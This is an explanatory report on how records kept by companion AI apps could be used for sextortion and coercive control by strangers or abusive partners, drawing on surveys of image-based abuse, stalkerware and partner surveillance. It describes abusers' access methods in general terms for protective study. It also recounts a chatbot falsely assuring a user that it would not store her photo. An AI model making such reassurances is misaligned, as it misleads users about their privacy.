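# Companion AI records as material for extortion and coercive control

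## What companion AI is, and when a record becomes leverage

Companion AI is a chatbot or device sold or used as a friend, partner or confidant. People talk to these products about sex, money, illness and their marriages, and the products store much of the conversation. A companion record is anything such a product stores about a user: chats, remembered facts, images, voice recordings, payments and account details. A blackmailer can use this record to threaten the user, and an abusive partner can use it as another way to watch and punish them.

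### The products

"AI companionship" is a loose term. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) uses it for chatbots that people build simulated relationships with, whether they come for advice, emotional support or role-play.

Dedicated companion apps centre on one character, or a few, that the user designs. Replika, one of the best known, allows a single companion, shown as an animated figure in its own room, and gives new users a long questionnaire about their desires and mental health. Role-play platforms such as Character.AI let users write and publish characters and talk to those other people have written. In *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) went through 30 apps screen by screen and found that 16 let users share their characters publicly and 13 did not (the remaining app barely worked). They suspect that apps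 offering one personal "girlfriend" or "boyfriend" draw out more sensitive disclosures, but they did not test this.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are not designed as companions, but many people confide in them. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed young adults with AI romantic companions and found that ChatGPT was the most common platform. ChatGPT also has far more users overall, with 44% of US adults reporting that they use it, compared with 3% for Character.AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*. Research that covers only dedicated companion apps, including that of Brigham and her co-authors, therefore misses much of what people confide to AI.

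The rest are speakers, toys and wearables with a microphone and a voice. About a third of US adults own a smart speaker, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), but most speakers were bought to play music and answer questions, so this figure is not a count of companions.

### How many people use them

The number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025, according to a count cited by Rauh and colleagues. Brigham and colleagues searched Apple's and Google's app stores in October 2025 and found 489 apps with a persistent character, open-ended conversation and generative AI in place of scripted replies. The two counts used different methods, so the gap between 337 and 489 does not measure three months' growth.

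The number of users is harder to establish because estimates depend heavily on the survey question. At the high end, Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of US adults had tried a companion app at least once. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes 27% of internet-using US adults as "AI companion users", but it counts anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including amusement. Stricter questions produce much lower figures. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 10% of adults had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Verasight found that 8% called themselves frequent users of companion apps, and in a June 2026 YouGov poll, 10% said they had an ongoing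 personal friendship with a chatbot. For companionship in the ordinary sense, 4% to 10% of US adults is a safer estimate.

Teenagers report more use. Rauh and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once and about a third had discussed a serious matter with one instead of with a person.

### What people tell them

In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users, or roughly one in ten internet-using adults, had told AI things they would not tell other people. YouGov asked all adult citizens a similar question and found that 13% had confided a problem or secret that they had told no one else, rising to 23% of those under 30. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of June 2026 gives a higher figure, 32% of AI users, but it asked a broader question, about withholding something from a friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo also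 sells a private chatbot service and did not weight its results.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center published some of the things its respondents said they tell only to AI. Much of it is harmless, such as growing peppers or recipes for dishes the writer pretends to cook well. Other answers mention cheating, spousal abuse, suicidal thoughts, a sexually transmitted disease, addiction and hatred of a supervisor. One person wrote, "I tell AI that I'm bisexual." Another shares secrets that friends asked them to keep, so a record can also expose people who never used the product.

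People tend to confide more in companion AI over time. For *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had had a romantic relationship with an AI. Thirteen came to share personal details as the relationship developed, including sexual experiences, traumatic memories, photographs, medical conditions and finances. One woman hesitated to send a picture of herself and told the chatbot she was worried about privacy. She sent it after the chatbot replied that it would not store the picture, but that reply was generated text and had no effect on what the company kept.

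Many companion users confide in AI without much confidence that their chats are private. In the Elon survey, 73% said they were open and honest with AI, while only 31% had much trust that the conversations were private.

The records that result come in several kinds:

| Kind of record | A plain example |
|---|---|
| Chats | A message describing an affair |
| Memories | A saved note that the user has not come out to her parents |
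| Images and files | A nude selfie, or a photographed blood test |
| Voice | A recording of a late-night call with the companion |
| Preferences | A tick beside "secret affair" in a sign-up questionnaire |
| Payments | A monthly charge from an app with "girlfriend" in its name |
| Account data | An email address, telephone number and date of birth |

Brigham and colleagues found the "secret affair" box among the interests that one app, BALA AI, offers its users. KFF, a health policy organisation, estimated in early 2026 that 13% of the US public had uploaded personal medical information to an AI tool. A chatbot's memory feature stores facts or summaries about the user and carries them from one conversation to the next. An intruder can learn from a few lines of summary what might otherwise take months of reading.

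### Sextortion, coercive control and stalkerware

Sextortion means threatening to expose sexual material to obtain money, sex or other compliance. Researchers have mostly focused on images. *Prevalence of Online Sexual Offenses Against Children in the US*, for instance, defines it as a threat to spread sexual images to get money, more images or sexual activity. A 2026 review, *Technology-facilitated gender-based violence against women and girls in sub-Saharan Africa*, also includes threats to release private digital conversations. This wider definition fits companion records better because most of them are text.

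Coercive control is a sustained pattern of monitoring, isolation, threats and rules that takes away a partner's freedom, even if no single act is dramatic. *Detecting Patterns of Intimate Partner Violence* adopts the World Health Organization's list of controlling behaviours, which includes cutting a person off from family and friends, monitoring their movements and restricting their access to money, work, education or medical care.

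Stalkerware is software that someone installs on another person's device to monitor them secretly. It is one tool of technology-facilitated abuse, which Koukopoulos, Janickyj and Tanczer (2025), in *Defining and Conceptualizing Technology-Facilitated Abuse (“Tech Abuse”)*, describe as the misuse or repurposing of digital systems to harass, coerce or abuse. Much of that abuse needs no special software.

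### Four conditions for leverage

A sensitive record becomes leverage only when four conditions hold: someone gets access to it, that person can tie it to an individual, exposure would hurt the individual, and the threat is believable.

Ruth, an invented user, is a married primary-school teacher. For a year she has talked most nights to a companion she named Theo. Some of the chats are sexual, and in others she complains about her husband and her head teacher.

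*Access.* The record is only a risk until somebody obtains a copy of the chats. That person might be a stranger who found them in a leak, or Ruth's husband, who knows the passcode to her phone.

*Identity.* Ruth signed up under a nickname, but she used her everyday email address and mentioned her school by name during the year. Nine of the 17 people Ma and colleagues interviewed took care to protect their own or other people's identities with invented personas, pseudonyms or masked faces, but several admitted that they let real details slip as their trust grew. A long record is therefore likely to be easier to trace than a short one.

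The harm exposure would do to Ruth depends on who sees the chats. A stranger on the other side of the world would not care, but her husband or the parents at her school might. Similarly, 11 of the 17 interviewees feared their conversations would be exposed, above all to friends, family or colleagues.

Some people hide from their partner that they use a companion at all, and for them a payment receipt could do as much damage as a transcript. Willoughby and colleagues surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were in committed relationships, and 15% often chatted with an AI romantic companion. Among regular users, 30% said their partner knew nothing about it. Of the frequent users who were hiding their use, 69% thought it important that their partner not learn its full extent. The sample came from an online panel, and the two institutes behind the report exist partly to promote marriage, so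 the exact percentages deserve some caution.

*Belief.* Ruth then receives a message that quotes two of her own sentences and names her head teacher, so she has good reason to believe the sender has the rest of the record. She might have dismissed a vague claim to "know what you did" as spam. Bluffs sometimes work because a frightened person may pay someone who holds nothing, but those cases don't involve a companion record.

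Removing one condition changes the outcome, but how much depends on who has the record. If Ruth had used a throwaway address and never mentioned the school, a stranger with a year of her erotic chats wouldn't know who wrote them, but her husband would if he read them on her phone.

### Three kinds of adversary

A remote stranger who wants to extort someone has to obtain the record, work out whose it is, find somebody whose opinion the victim cares about, and prove that the threat is real. Each step can fail. But a single leak may expose thousands of people, and the attacker needs only a few of them to pay.

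A partner with physical or account access begins near the end of that sequence. He or she knows whose phone it is, who the victim's family and employer are, and usually which passage would hurt most. The partner needs little technical skill. Security researchers use the term "UI-bound adversary" for an attacker who works only through a product's ordinary screens, often with the victim's own device or password. The partner also does not need to threaten publication. If the victim was hiding the chats from the partner in particular, the exposure happens when the partner reads them. The partner may then want obedience, an explanation or an end to the conversations more than money.

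Few organisations that lawfully hold the data have a motive to blackmail a user, but they may use the record in ways the user did not expect, or pass it to someone who does have a motive. The company behind the app has the record and usually knows whose it is. A supplier that processes the chats or an employer that runs a work account may too. Courts can also compel disclosure, and only 25% of the people in DuckDuckGo's sample knew that law enforcement can subpoena AI chats. Seven interviewees in Ma and colleagues' study worried about what platforms did with their data. One pointed out that US law sometimes protects what a person tells a spouse but has no equivalent protection for what a person tells a machine.

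### How much is known

There is much less direct evidence about companion records than about intimate images and phone surveillance. The scoping review *Sextortion* drew on 24 studies. Eight of them measured how common the crime is, and between 4.0% and 18.7% of adults in those eight reported having been victims. None of the companion studies described above gives a comparable estimate. Ma and colleagues recorded what 17 people feared. Brigham and colleagues recorded what apps collect and permit, but did not try to misuse the apps. Willoughby and colleagues asked about secrecy between partners, on which they found almost no earlier data, but did not report how often a discovered chat led to threats or control.

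Much of the case for concern rests on a few incidents and on inference from similar kinds of data. The inference is reasonable for a nude selfie sent to a chatbot, which is as dangerous in a blackmailer's hands as one sent to a person. It is weaker for text, because anybody could have typed a chat log, and a victim who can plausibly deny having written it may be harder to frighten than one whose face appears in a photograph.

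## How sextortion works

Many sextortion cases begin as flirtation. Associated Press' *A Canadian teen was blackmailed after sending nude images* (2026) describes a teenage boy who thought he was talking to a girl. After he sent the nude photograph she wanted, the scammer demanded money and threatened to post the picture to his family, his friends and his boss. Reporters traced the scammer to Nigeria, where people call such online fraudsters "Yahoo Boys".

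### The stages of a case

Strangers usually get sexual images by asking the victim for them. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarizes complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, victims most often believe they are talking to someone their own age who wants a relationship, or to someone offering something of value. A partner may already have pictures that the victim sent willingly. Other people take the images in secret or steal them. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries for *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*. Of these adults, 14.2% said that someone had photographed or filmed them nude or in a sexual situation without permission, and 9.7% said that someone had stolen such images from a device or account. Theft is the closest parallel to a leaked or opened companion AI record,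 because the thief doesn't have to persuade the victim to send anything.

*Finding an audience.* A stranger, unlike a partner, has to find out whose opinion the victim cares about. The victim's social media account may be enough if it lists their friends, school and workplace.

The threat and the demand tend to arrive together. Some extortionists want money, and others want more images, which give them more to threaten with. The FBI notes that some also threaten violence.

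Paying may not end the extortion, because the extorter can keep a copy and now knows that the victim will pay. There is little good evidence on how often extorters make a second demand, or how often strangers carry out the threat when a victim refuses. Umbach and her co-authors found that 14.5% of adults had received a threat and that 12.3% had had an image sent or shown to others without permission. Some of that sharing came with no threat beforehand, so we can't tell from these figures how many threats were never carried out. Several respondents described images that never surfaced. One Dutch woman said that the man had kept all the footage to himself and still had it.

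### Strangers and partners

Umbach and colleagues cite an analysis of Reddit posts by people seeking help, in which strangers were more often behind financial sextortion, while current and former partners were typically behind threats with other aims. Umbach's co-author Nicola Henry told OUTinPerth, an Australian LGBTQ+ news outlet, that an abuser may use intimate images to keep a victim in the relationship, to influence a custody dispute or an application for an intervention order (a court order restraining the abuser), or to force an unwanted sexual act.

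The typical victims differ as well. Xinhua's *Social media giants failing to address rising rates of sexual extortion* (2026) reports that men aged 18 to 24 were the group most affected in complaints to Australia's online safety regulator. Men were also somewhat more likely than women to report a threat in the ten-country survey. But among victims of any image-based abuse, 23.6% of women named a current partner as the perpetrator, compared with 15.2% of men, and women were twice as likely as men to have suffered other abuse from the same person. For many of these women, the image was probably part of a wider pattern of control.

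Henry also told OUTinPerth that an intimate partner is more likely than a financial scammer to be the perpetrator of sextortion. The evidence on adults tends to support this but doesn't settle it. Almost half of the victims in the ten-country survey said the perpetrator was a current or former partner, as did about 40% of the image-abuse victims in *Technology-Facilitated Abuse in Intimate Partner Violence (IPV)* (Gann and Cohen, 2024), a study funded by the US Justice Department. Both figures cover the sharing of images as well as threats, so neither measures sextortion alone. Among teenagers, however, *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents*, a survey of 1,953 young people by Australia's online safety regulator and its Institute of Criminology, found that two-thirds of victims had only ever met the perpetrator online.

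None of these surveys measured how long the threats lasted. The demands suggest that partner cases last longer, because a stranger with many targets has reason to press hard and move on, whereas a demand to stay in a relationship has no natural end. In Henry and Umbach's *Sextortion* (a survey paper, not the scoping review with the same short title), 85.2% of the people who admitted making such threats had also received one. Henry suggests this may be retaliation, with each person holding images of the other.

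Victims of either kind often keep quiet. In the ten-country survey, 38.8% of image-abuse victims had gone to the police, an agency or a platform, 14.3% had told only someone they knew, and 30.9% had told nobody. The rest declined to answer. The most common response was to confront the perpetrator, which more people found unhelpful than helpful. A threat the perpetrator never carries out can be especially hard to report. One Dutch woman wrote, "Nothing was ever posted online, so I couldn't do anything."

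Victims who do report may get little help. Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 survivors of image abuse for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* and concluded that platforms' reporting systems were hostile, opaque and ineffective. Thirteen interviews cannot show how common that experience is, but Pijlman (2026) also found, in *Sextortion Is Common, but Victims Receive Little Support*, that only a small group of Dutch victims sought and received help.

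### How common it is

The 14.5% figure comes from a single survey, which YouGov ran in mid-2023 with at least 1,600 adults in each country. Henry and Umbach published the figure in 2024 and the later paper repeats it, so the two papers are not independent evidence for it. The news site Refractor gives the highest national rates as 17.3% in Mexico, 16% in the United States, 15.9% in Australia and 14.3% in South Korea. Across all ten countries, 4.8% of respondents admitted threatening someone else.

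Other surveys have found much lower rates. Pijlman found that 3.6% of a representative panel of 4,682 Dutch people aged 16 to 97 had ever experienced sextortion. Gann and Cohen surveyed 2,521 US adults in November 2022 and found that 7.7% had ever experienced image abuse, which included both threats and actual sharing. That is less than half the US rate for threats alone in the ten-country survey, even though Gann and Cohen also counted incidents from childhood. Their survey company recruits its panel by sampling postal addresses, which generally gives more reliable estimates than a panel of volunteers, so the lower figure deserves more weight for US adults.

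Rates are higher among young people. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025) and found that one in five teenagers had experienced sextortion. The Australian rate for ages 16 to 18 was 11.3%, and about a third of those victims had experienced it more than once.

Complaint figures count only people who reported sextortion. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about it in 2025 and referred over 5,700 involving minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The average losses below are the FBI's loss totals divided by its complaint counts, so they include people who paid nothing.

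| Age of complainant | Submissions | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $1.3 million | $115 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $7.3 million | $330 |
| 30–39 | 11,855 | $8.1 million | $680 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | $6.5 million | $835 |
| 50–59 | 5,139 | $6.2 million | $1,204 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | $14.9 million | $2,433 |

People in their twenties file the most sextortion complaints, but people over 60 account for a third of the money lost in cases where the FBI knows the victim's age. Public attention has gone mainly to teenagers, who lose the least money but sometimes die as a result. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (2026) says 2026 is on track to be the worst year yet for financial sextortion of teens. In Australia, more than 2,000 people complained to the regulator in the last six months of 2025.

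### What it costs victims

The money people send to extorters is only part of the damage. Gann and Cohen asked victims of image abuse, cyberstalking, and doxing (publishing someone's personal information without consent) what the abuse had cost them. They counted damaged property, moving house, medical and mental health care, new devices and accounts, and lost earnings. Despite its title, the study covers people abused by strangers as well as by partners.

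Victims lost an average of $8,874 (95% confidence interval $4,849 to $12,902), about half of it in lost earnings. Only 40% of victims lost any money. Among them, the median loss was $3,000, but a few very large losses raised the mean to $23,787. In one case, a woman's partner photographed her without her knowledge, and a different partner later cyberstalked her. She quit her job and was out of work for more than two years. Gann and Cohen put her losses at nearly $200,000.

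People who had suffered only image abuse lost $3,113 on average, while those who had suffered two or more of the three kinds of abuse lost $24,848. The second group contained only 94 people and its confidence interval runs from about $9,000 to $41,000, but the large gap suggests that a threat over images is much more damaging when combined with stalking or the release of other private information.

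These estimates are rough because respondents chose from ranges, and the researchers used the midpoints and valued missed work at the average US wage. The totals exclude bills that insurers paid and any future costs, although 38% of the victims receiving mental health care were still in treatment. Gann and Cohen measured threats and sharing together, so there is no separate figure for sextortion.

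### Bluffs and fabricated images

Some extorters only pretend to have compromising material. In the most familiar bluff, the sender emails everyone on a list of leaked addresses and passwords, claiming to have recorded each person through their webcam and quoting an old password as proof. The password shows only that a website once leaked it, but a frightened reader may take it as evidence that the sender has had access to their computer. Each message costs almost nothing to send, so the scheme can be profitable even if nearly everyone deletes it. The FBI describes a related tactic in cases involving children, where the first contact is a threat from someone who claims to already have a revealing picture.

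An extorter can also use AI to fabricate a sexual image to show, and needs only an ordinary photograph of the victim's face to do so. Two in five of the extorted Australian adolescents said the perpetrator had used digitally manipulated material. Thorn also counts threats involving images that other people might believe show the victim, even if they do not.

In the ten-country sample of adults, 8.0% said someone had made a digitally altered nude or sexual image of them without permission. An earlier survey by Umbach found 1.2% for "deepfake" images, meaning realistic AI-made fakes. The wording probably explains some of the difference, because a crude photo edit counts as digitally altered. Both surveys are old given how quickly image generators change, and the 8.0% figure dates from mid-2023.

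An extorter with no access to anyone's chats or photographs can still frighten people into paying with a bluff or a fake image. A leak of companion data therefore adds to a crime that would go on without it. But the more empty threats people receive, the more reason they have to ignore the next one, so an extorter who wants a response needs proof. A few lines from a private conversation would provide it. Quoting a real confession next to a fake nude could also make the image more convincing, though this last possibility is an inference that none of the surveys above measured.

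Because AI can fake photographs, victims facing exposure can also now claim that a real one is fake. Friends and employers may believe this, but an intimate partner who took the photograph or received it directly will not, so the defence is of little use when the partner is both the extorter and the audience.

### From images to written confessions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns pictures, but some of it should also apply to text. Victims threatened with exposure of text probably stay silent too, since shame about an affair or an illness can keep a person from seeking help just as shame about a nude photograph can. The demands probably also differ in the same way, because they depend on who the extorter is and what they want from the victim.

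Leverage also seems to depend more on stigma than on nudity itself. Umbach and colleagues suggest that relaxed attitudes to nudity may be one reason for the lower rates of image abuse in the European countries they surveyed, though they did not test this. Among LGBTQ+ respondents, 38.5% reported image abuse, compared with 20.5% of other respondents. One explanation the researchers offer is that perpetrators use images to out people, which a written message can do more explicitly than many photographs.

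Sextortion prevalence rates can't be applied to companion chats, because the rates depend on how many people have intimate images that someone else can obtain, and no one has made the equivalent count for chats. The victims may also differ. Young men make up a large share of financial sextortion victims at least partly because scammers approach them with a flirtatious false identity, whereas a leak of companion chats would expose whoever used the product.

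Gann and Cohen's results on doxing are the nearest figures for harm from private information other than images. Their definition includes sexual history and medical information, but also home addresses and telephone numbers. Half of doxing victims blamed a stranger or did not know who had done it, and only about one in six named a current or former partner. Victims of doxing alone lost $5,332 on average, more than victims of image abuse alone. But there were just 66 of them and the confidence interval includes zero, so the difference does not establish that text leads to larger financial losses than images.

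Text is easier to deny than a photograph. Denial gets harder as the record gets longer, though, because a year of conversations will contain dates, names and small events that other people can check. Text also takes longer to understand. A parent at the school where Ruth, the invented teacher, works could take in a photograph at a glance but would have to read her chats.

A long record can also reveal things that a photograph cannot, such as the reason for an affair, a diagnosis, or a night when the user thought about suicide, which a former partner could raise in a custody dispute. It may also contain plans. If Ruth had asked Theo how to leave her husband, and had mentioned the week she meant to go and the friend she would stay with, her husband could use this to stop her without threatening to publish anything.

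## How abusive partners monitor and control through technology

An abusive partner can control someone by letting her know that he is watching. He reads her messages or tracks her location, then mentions something he could only have learned that way. She can't tell how much else he has seen, so she starts to limit what she writes, whom she meets and where she goes. Most of the detailed research concerns men who abuse women, although about as many men as women say that someone has used technology to monitor or control them.

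### From monitoring to self-censorship

Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical teacher, texts her sister that she is tired of being married. Her husband sees the message on her phone and says nothing until dinner the next day, when he asks whether she is still tired of him. Although he hasn't demanded anything, Ruth may stop telling her sister about the marriage, and if she can't work out how he knew, she may stop talking about it to anyone.

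For *Technology-facilitated abuse*, Flynn, Hindes and Powell (2022) interviewed 20 victims and 10 perpetrators in Australia. Control emerged as the main motive in both groups' interviews, and victims commonly described feeling constantly watched. In Monash Lens' *Half of Australians have experienced technology-facilitated abuse in their lifetimes*, they add that some perpetrators broke into victims' accounts instead of contacting them, because police often could not detect or prove the break-ins.

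Victims can be more afraid when they don't know how the abuser finds things out. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) describes accounts of abusers in New York who knew specific details of victims' calls, texts and emails. Most victims never learned how, and some spoke as if the abuser knew things by magic. Many felt that the abuse was unavoidable because they suspected there was spyware on their phones and saw no obvious way to remove it.

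Some victims respond by withdrawing. Sixteen people told Freed and her co-authors that victims often felt their only option was to close all their social media accounts. This cuts a victim off from friends and may not work, since the abuser can still post about her. In *One in three victims of tech-enabled abuse face real-world consequences* (2026), a survey by the security software company Kaspersky, 42% reported becoming more cautious online, 17% had reduced their digital presence and 11% had limited contact with friends or family. The survey covered abuse by anyone, so it is only a rough guide to how people respond to abuse by a partner.

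Abusers also isolate victims more directly. Freed and colleagues heard of abusers who deleted contacts they disliked, or used the victim's account to send messages meant to damage her friendships. One woman looking for work said her abuser contacted potential employers in her name and sabotaged the meetings she had arranged.

Many of these abusers believe, or say they believe, that their partner is unfaithful. *Comparing User Perceptions of Anti-Stalkerware Apps with the Technical Reality* (2022) summarises a study of online infidelity forums by Bellini and colleagues, who found that people used this suspicion to justify surveillance. They wanted to collect evidence and to understand and control their partner's behaviour. Bellini's team described a cycle in which the abuser sets expectations, changes his attitude, escalates and then reflects on what he has done. An abuser could easily use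 a partner's erotic chats with an AI companion to justify surveillance in the same way.

### Threats of exposure and the danger of leaving

An abuser who has private information can threaten to reveal it if the victim reports him or leaves. If she does so anyway, he may expose it to punish her. Twenty-eight of Freed and colleagues' participants said that abusers used technology to expose private information, most commonly intimate images. One survivor's abuser had her passwords and used her own accounts to send naked pictures of her to her friends. He also threatened to send them to her workplace. A case worker described a threat to announce on Facebook that a woman was HIV positive, which her family did not know. A partner could also find this kind of information in a companion AI record.

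Freed and colleagues found that digital harassment often began or escalated when the abuser lost physical access to the victim. Many of the Australian victims said that a partner's abuse had started during the relationship and escalated after it ended. After separation, some abusers kept watching the victim through their children's devices. Participants in the New York study knew of at least ten cases in which an abuser had given a device to a child he shared with the victim. The victim may have no right to take the device away, because the abuser is legally entitled to contact the child.

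Standard security advice can therefore be dangerous. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out that a victim who changes a password, removes an account or resets a device may alert or provoke the abuser, or destroy evidence. They took 2,797 questions from a Reddit forum about stalking and examined the answers from web searches, Reddit threads and chatbots. In a sample they checked by hand, 17.3% of web pages, 13.3% of Reddit threads and 19.6% of chatbot responses contained damaging guidance. All five chatbots, including two built for survivors, sometimes gave answers that did not account for the risk that the abuser might escalate.

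### How abusers get access

Freed and colleagues' study is the most useful guide to how partners get private data. The researchers spoke to 89 people through New York City's five Family Justice Centers, which offer services to survivors of domestic violence. Thirty-nine were survivors, who took part in 11 focus groups. The other 50 were case workers, social workers, lawyers and police officers who together had helped hundreds of survivors. The researchers identified 27 types of attack and sorted them into four categories.

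| Category | What abusers did | Participants who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of devices and accounts | Bought and paid for the victim's device | 20 |
| | Controlled the victim's accounts, often through a shared phone plan | 27 |
| Compromise of devices and accounts | Persuaded the victim to share passwords while the relationship was good | 28 |
| | Got into accounts remotely, typically by guessing | 26 |
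| | Looked through the victim's device without her knowledge | 16 |
| Harmful messages and posts | Harassed the victim on social media | 49 |
| Exposure of private information | Revealed private facts or images to other people | 28 |

These numbers are counts of the participants who raised each subject, so they can't be read as rates of abuse. A social worker who raised a subject may have had dozens of clients in mind. All the survivors were women, and all but one said they no longer lived with the abuser.

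Most of the attacks took no advanced computing skill. Many victims had given their partner a password as a sign of trust, and when the relationship turned bad, the abuser used threats or violence to demand more passwords. When victims said they had been hacked, the abuser had often guessed the answers to their security questions from knowing their personal details. At least seven survivors said the abuser always got in, even when they opened new accounts.

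One woman had kept a journal of the abuse on her device. Her abuser told her the device needed an update, forced the password out of her and deleted the journal. Several other survivors had also lost evidence this way. The journal closely resembles a companion AI record because it was a private written account of the relationship that the abuser could both read and destroy.

Professionals often advise survivors to get a new phone that the abuser does not own. Some survivors cannot afford one because the abuser is the family's only earner.

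### The UI-bound adversary

Freed and colleagues coined the term "UI-bound adversary" (UI stands for user interface) for this kind of attacker. Once the abuser has signed in as the victim or made her unlock the phone, he has the same access she does. He does not exploit software flaws or use forensic tools to search the device.

Passwords are a weak defence against an abusive partner, who can often guess them or force the victim to reveal them. Two-factor authentication, in which a service also asks for a code sent to a phone, can even help the abuser. One case manager described a woman who could not recover her Facebook account because the codes went to a number her abuser controlled.

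What an abuser can learn depends heavily on what the product displays and copies. If he owns the cloud backup account, for example, he may automatically receive the victim's texts, call logs, pictures and location through a service meant to protect her from losing them.

This research relies on what victims and professionals noticed. People are more likely to notice an abuser picking up their phone than well-hidden software, so the study may underestimate how often abusers use technical attacks. But it gives no reason to think such attacks are the usual method.

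### Spyware and dual-use apps

In 2018, Chatterjee and colleagues searched app stores and the wider web for software that people could use to spy on a partner. According to *Comparing User Perceptions of Anti-Stalkerware Apps with the Technical Reality*, they found both explicit spyware and dual-use apps, which have a legitimate purpose such as finding a lost phone. That purpose makes dual-use apps hard to remove from sale. *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues, 2022) notes that these apps are easily available because people also use them for things like locating children.

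*Technology-Facilitated Intimate Partner Violence* (Storey and Pina, 2025) cites a 2019 count of more than 200 apps that could work as stalkerware, plus 40 that sellers marketed specifically for spying on, tracking and controlling partners.

Freed and colleagues heard of 15 cases in which a victim only suspected spyware and three in which someone had confirmed it, for example by taking the device to a shop. None of the participants had used antivirus software to check, and the researchers did not examine the phones, so some of the suspicions may have been correct. The researchers heard many more accounts, 47 in total, of abusers tracking victims through location services, including ordinary phone-finding, parental-control and friend-finding apps.

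Security companies can count stalkerware only on phones that run their products. Kaspersky's *Half of adults have experienced tech-enabled abuse, but most don’t recognize it* (2026) reports that stalkerware affected more than 34,000 users in 2024 and 2025, and 127,000 over five years. Kaspersky also found 33 families of stalkerware it had not seen before. Its *The State of Stalkerware in 2023* (2024) explains that the company's data come from volunteers who use its consumer mobile security apps. The count leaves out monitoring apps that do not meet an agreed definition of stalkerware, so it probably misses most dual-use apps.

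The Coalition Against Stalkerware, an alliance that Kaspersky helped to found, reports 53,870 affected Kaspersky users in 2020, compared with an average of about 17,000 a year in 2024 and 2025. Some of this fall may reflect changes in who uses Kaspersky.

Other evidence, however, suggests that the stalkerware market has shrunk. AV-Comparatives' *Stalkerware Detection Test 2025* (2025) quotes Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, as saying that the number of vendors has noticeably fallen and that several popular products are the same software under different names. She suggests that US action against stalkerware makers and abusers' switch to cheap Bluetooth trackers may explain the decline. If abusers have switched to trackers, fewer stalkerware detections would not mean that fewer people are being followed.

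### Leaks from stalkerware companies

Stalkerware copies a victim's private data to a company's servers so that the abuser can view it. If the company leaks the data, strangers can see it too. The newsletter This Week in Security counts at least 26 stalkerware operations since 2017 that were hacked or otherwise exposed the data they had taken from people's phones.

Malwarebytes' *Millions of stalkerware users exposed again* (2025) describes several security failures at stalkerware companies. One company put screenshots of victims' devices on an unsecured server, and another exposed photographs of children. TechCrunch revealed a flaw shared by three apps that let outsiders see victims' messages, photos and locations. Malwarebytes' *Stalkerware apps go dark after data breach* (2025) says the flaw also exposed about 3.2 million customer email addresses, and that the company behind the apps later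 took everything offline without explanation.

Those 3.2 million addresses far outnumber Kaspersky's 34,000 affected users. The two figures are not directly comparable, because some customers may have signed up years earlier or never managed to install the software. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that detections by one security company miss most stalkerware.

A victim may never learn about such a leak, because the abuser holds the account and any warning sent to account holders would go to him. She also cannot close the account, and a stranger who finds her messages and photographs may have enough to identify and blackmail her.

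### How common partner monitoring is

The best population figures come from Australia. Powell, Flynn and Hindes (2022) surveyed 4,562 adults for *Technology-facilitated abuse*, a companion report to the interview study. About three-quarters came from a panel that uses random sampling, which makes the results more reliable than a purely volunteer survey's. They found that 51.0% of adults had experienced at least one of 30 abusive behaviours through technology in their lifetime. Monitoring and controlling behaviour was the most common type, at 33.7%.

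When asked about their most recent experience of this abuse, 36.7% of victims named a current or former partner (40% of female victims and 32% of male victims). These victims made up about 19% of all adults in the survey. The lifetime rate of partner abuse is probably higher, because someone whose partner abused them years ago might have named a stranger from a later incident.

The survey's question about the perpetrator covered every type of abuse, so it does not show how many people had a partner who monitored them. The survey also counts a single incident the same as years of surveillance, so the 33.7% is not a rate of coercive control. A better sign of a wider pattern is that 29.4% of victims said the same perpetrator had also tried to control or limit their behaviour. Among victims, 20.1% said the perpetrator had made them fear for their safety, but only 8.1% had reported the most recent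 abuse to the police.

Storey and Pina's analysis gives more detail about methods. They went through 4,501 cases reported to The Cyber Helpline, a British charity for victims of online harm, between March 2019 and March 2021. They classed 554 cases, or 12.3%, as abuse by an intimate partner. The most relevant methods of surveillance were:

| Method reported | Share of the 554 partner cases |
|---|---|
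| Unauthorised remote access to devices or accounts | 28.2% |
| Monitoring of internet use | 10.6% |
| Spyware | 7.6% |
| Cameras, bugs and trackers | 7.0% |
| Smart-home technology | 6.0% |

A case could involve several methods, and the researchers took victims' accounts as accurate. They counted anyone with whom the victim had had a brief romantic or sexual encounter as a partner, even if the encounter was entirely online. At least 45.1% of the relationships were online only. Many of the perpetrators were probably more like sextortion scammers than abusive husbands. Extortion made up 78.5% of cases involving brief relationships but only 10.6% of those involving longer ones. In longer relationships, unwanted contact was the main problem, and 14.9% of cases were mainly about unauthorised access, compared with 0.4% in brief ones.

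The helpline data contain little information about people who live with an abuser. The records include only four known cases of cohabitation, although this information was missing for about a quarter of the sample. Someone whose partner checks her phone may not be able to contact a helpline safely, so the most closely watched victims are probably the least likely to appear in the data.

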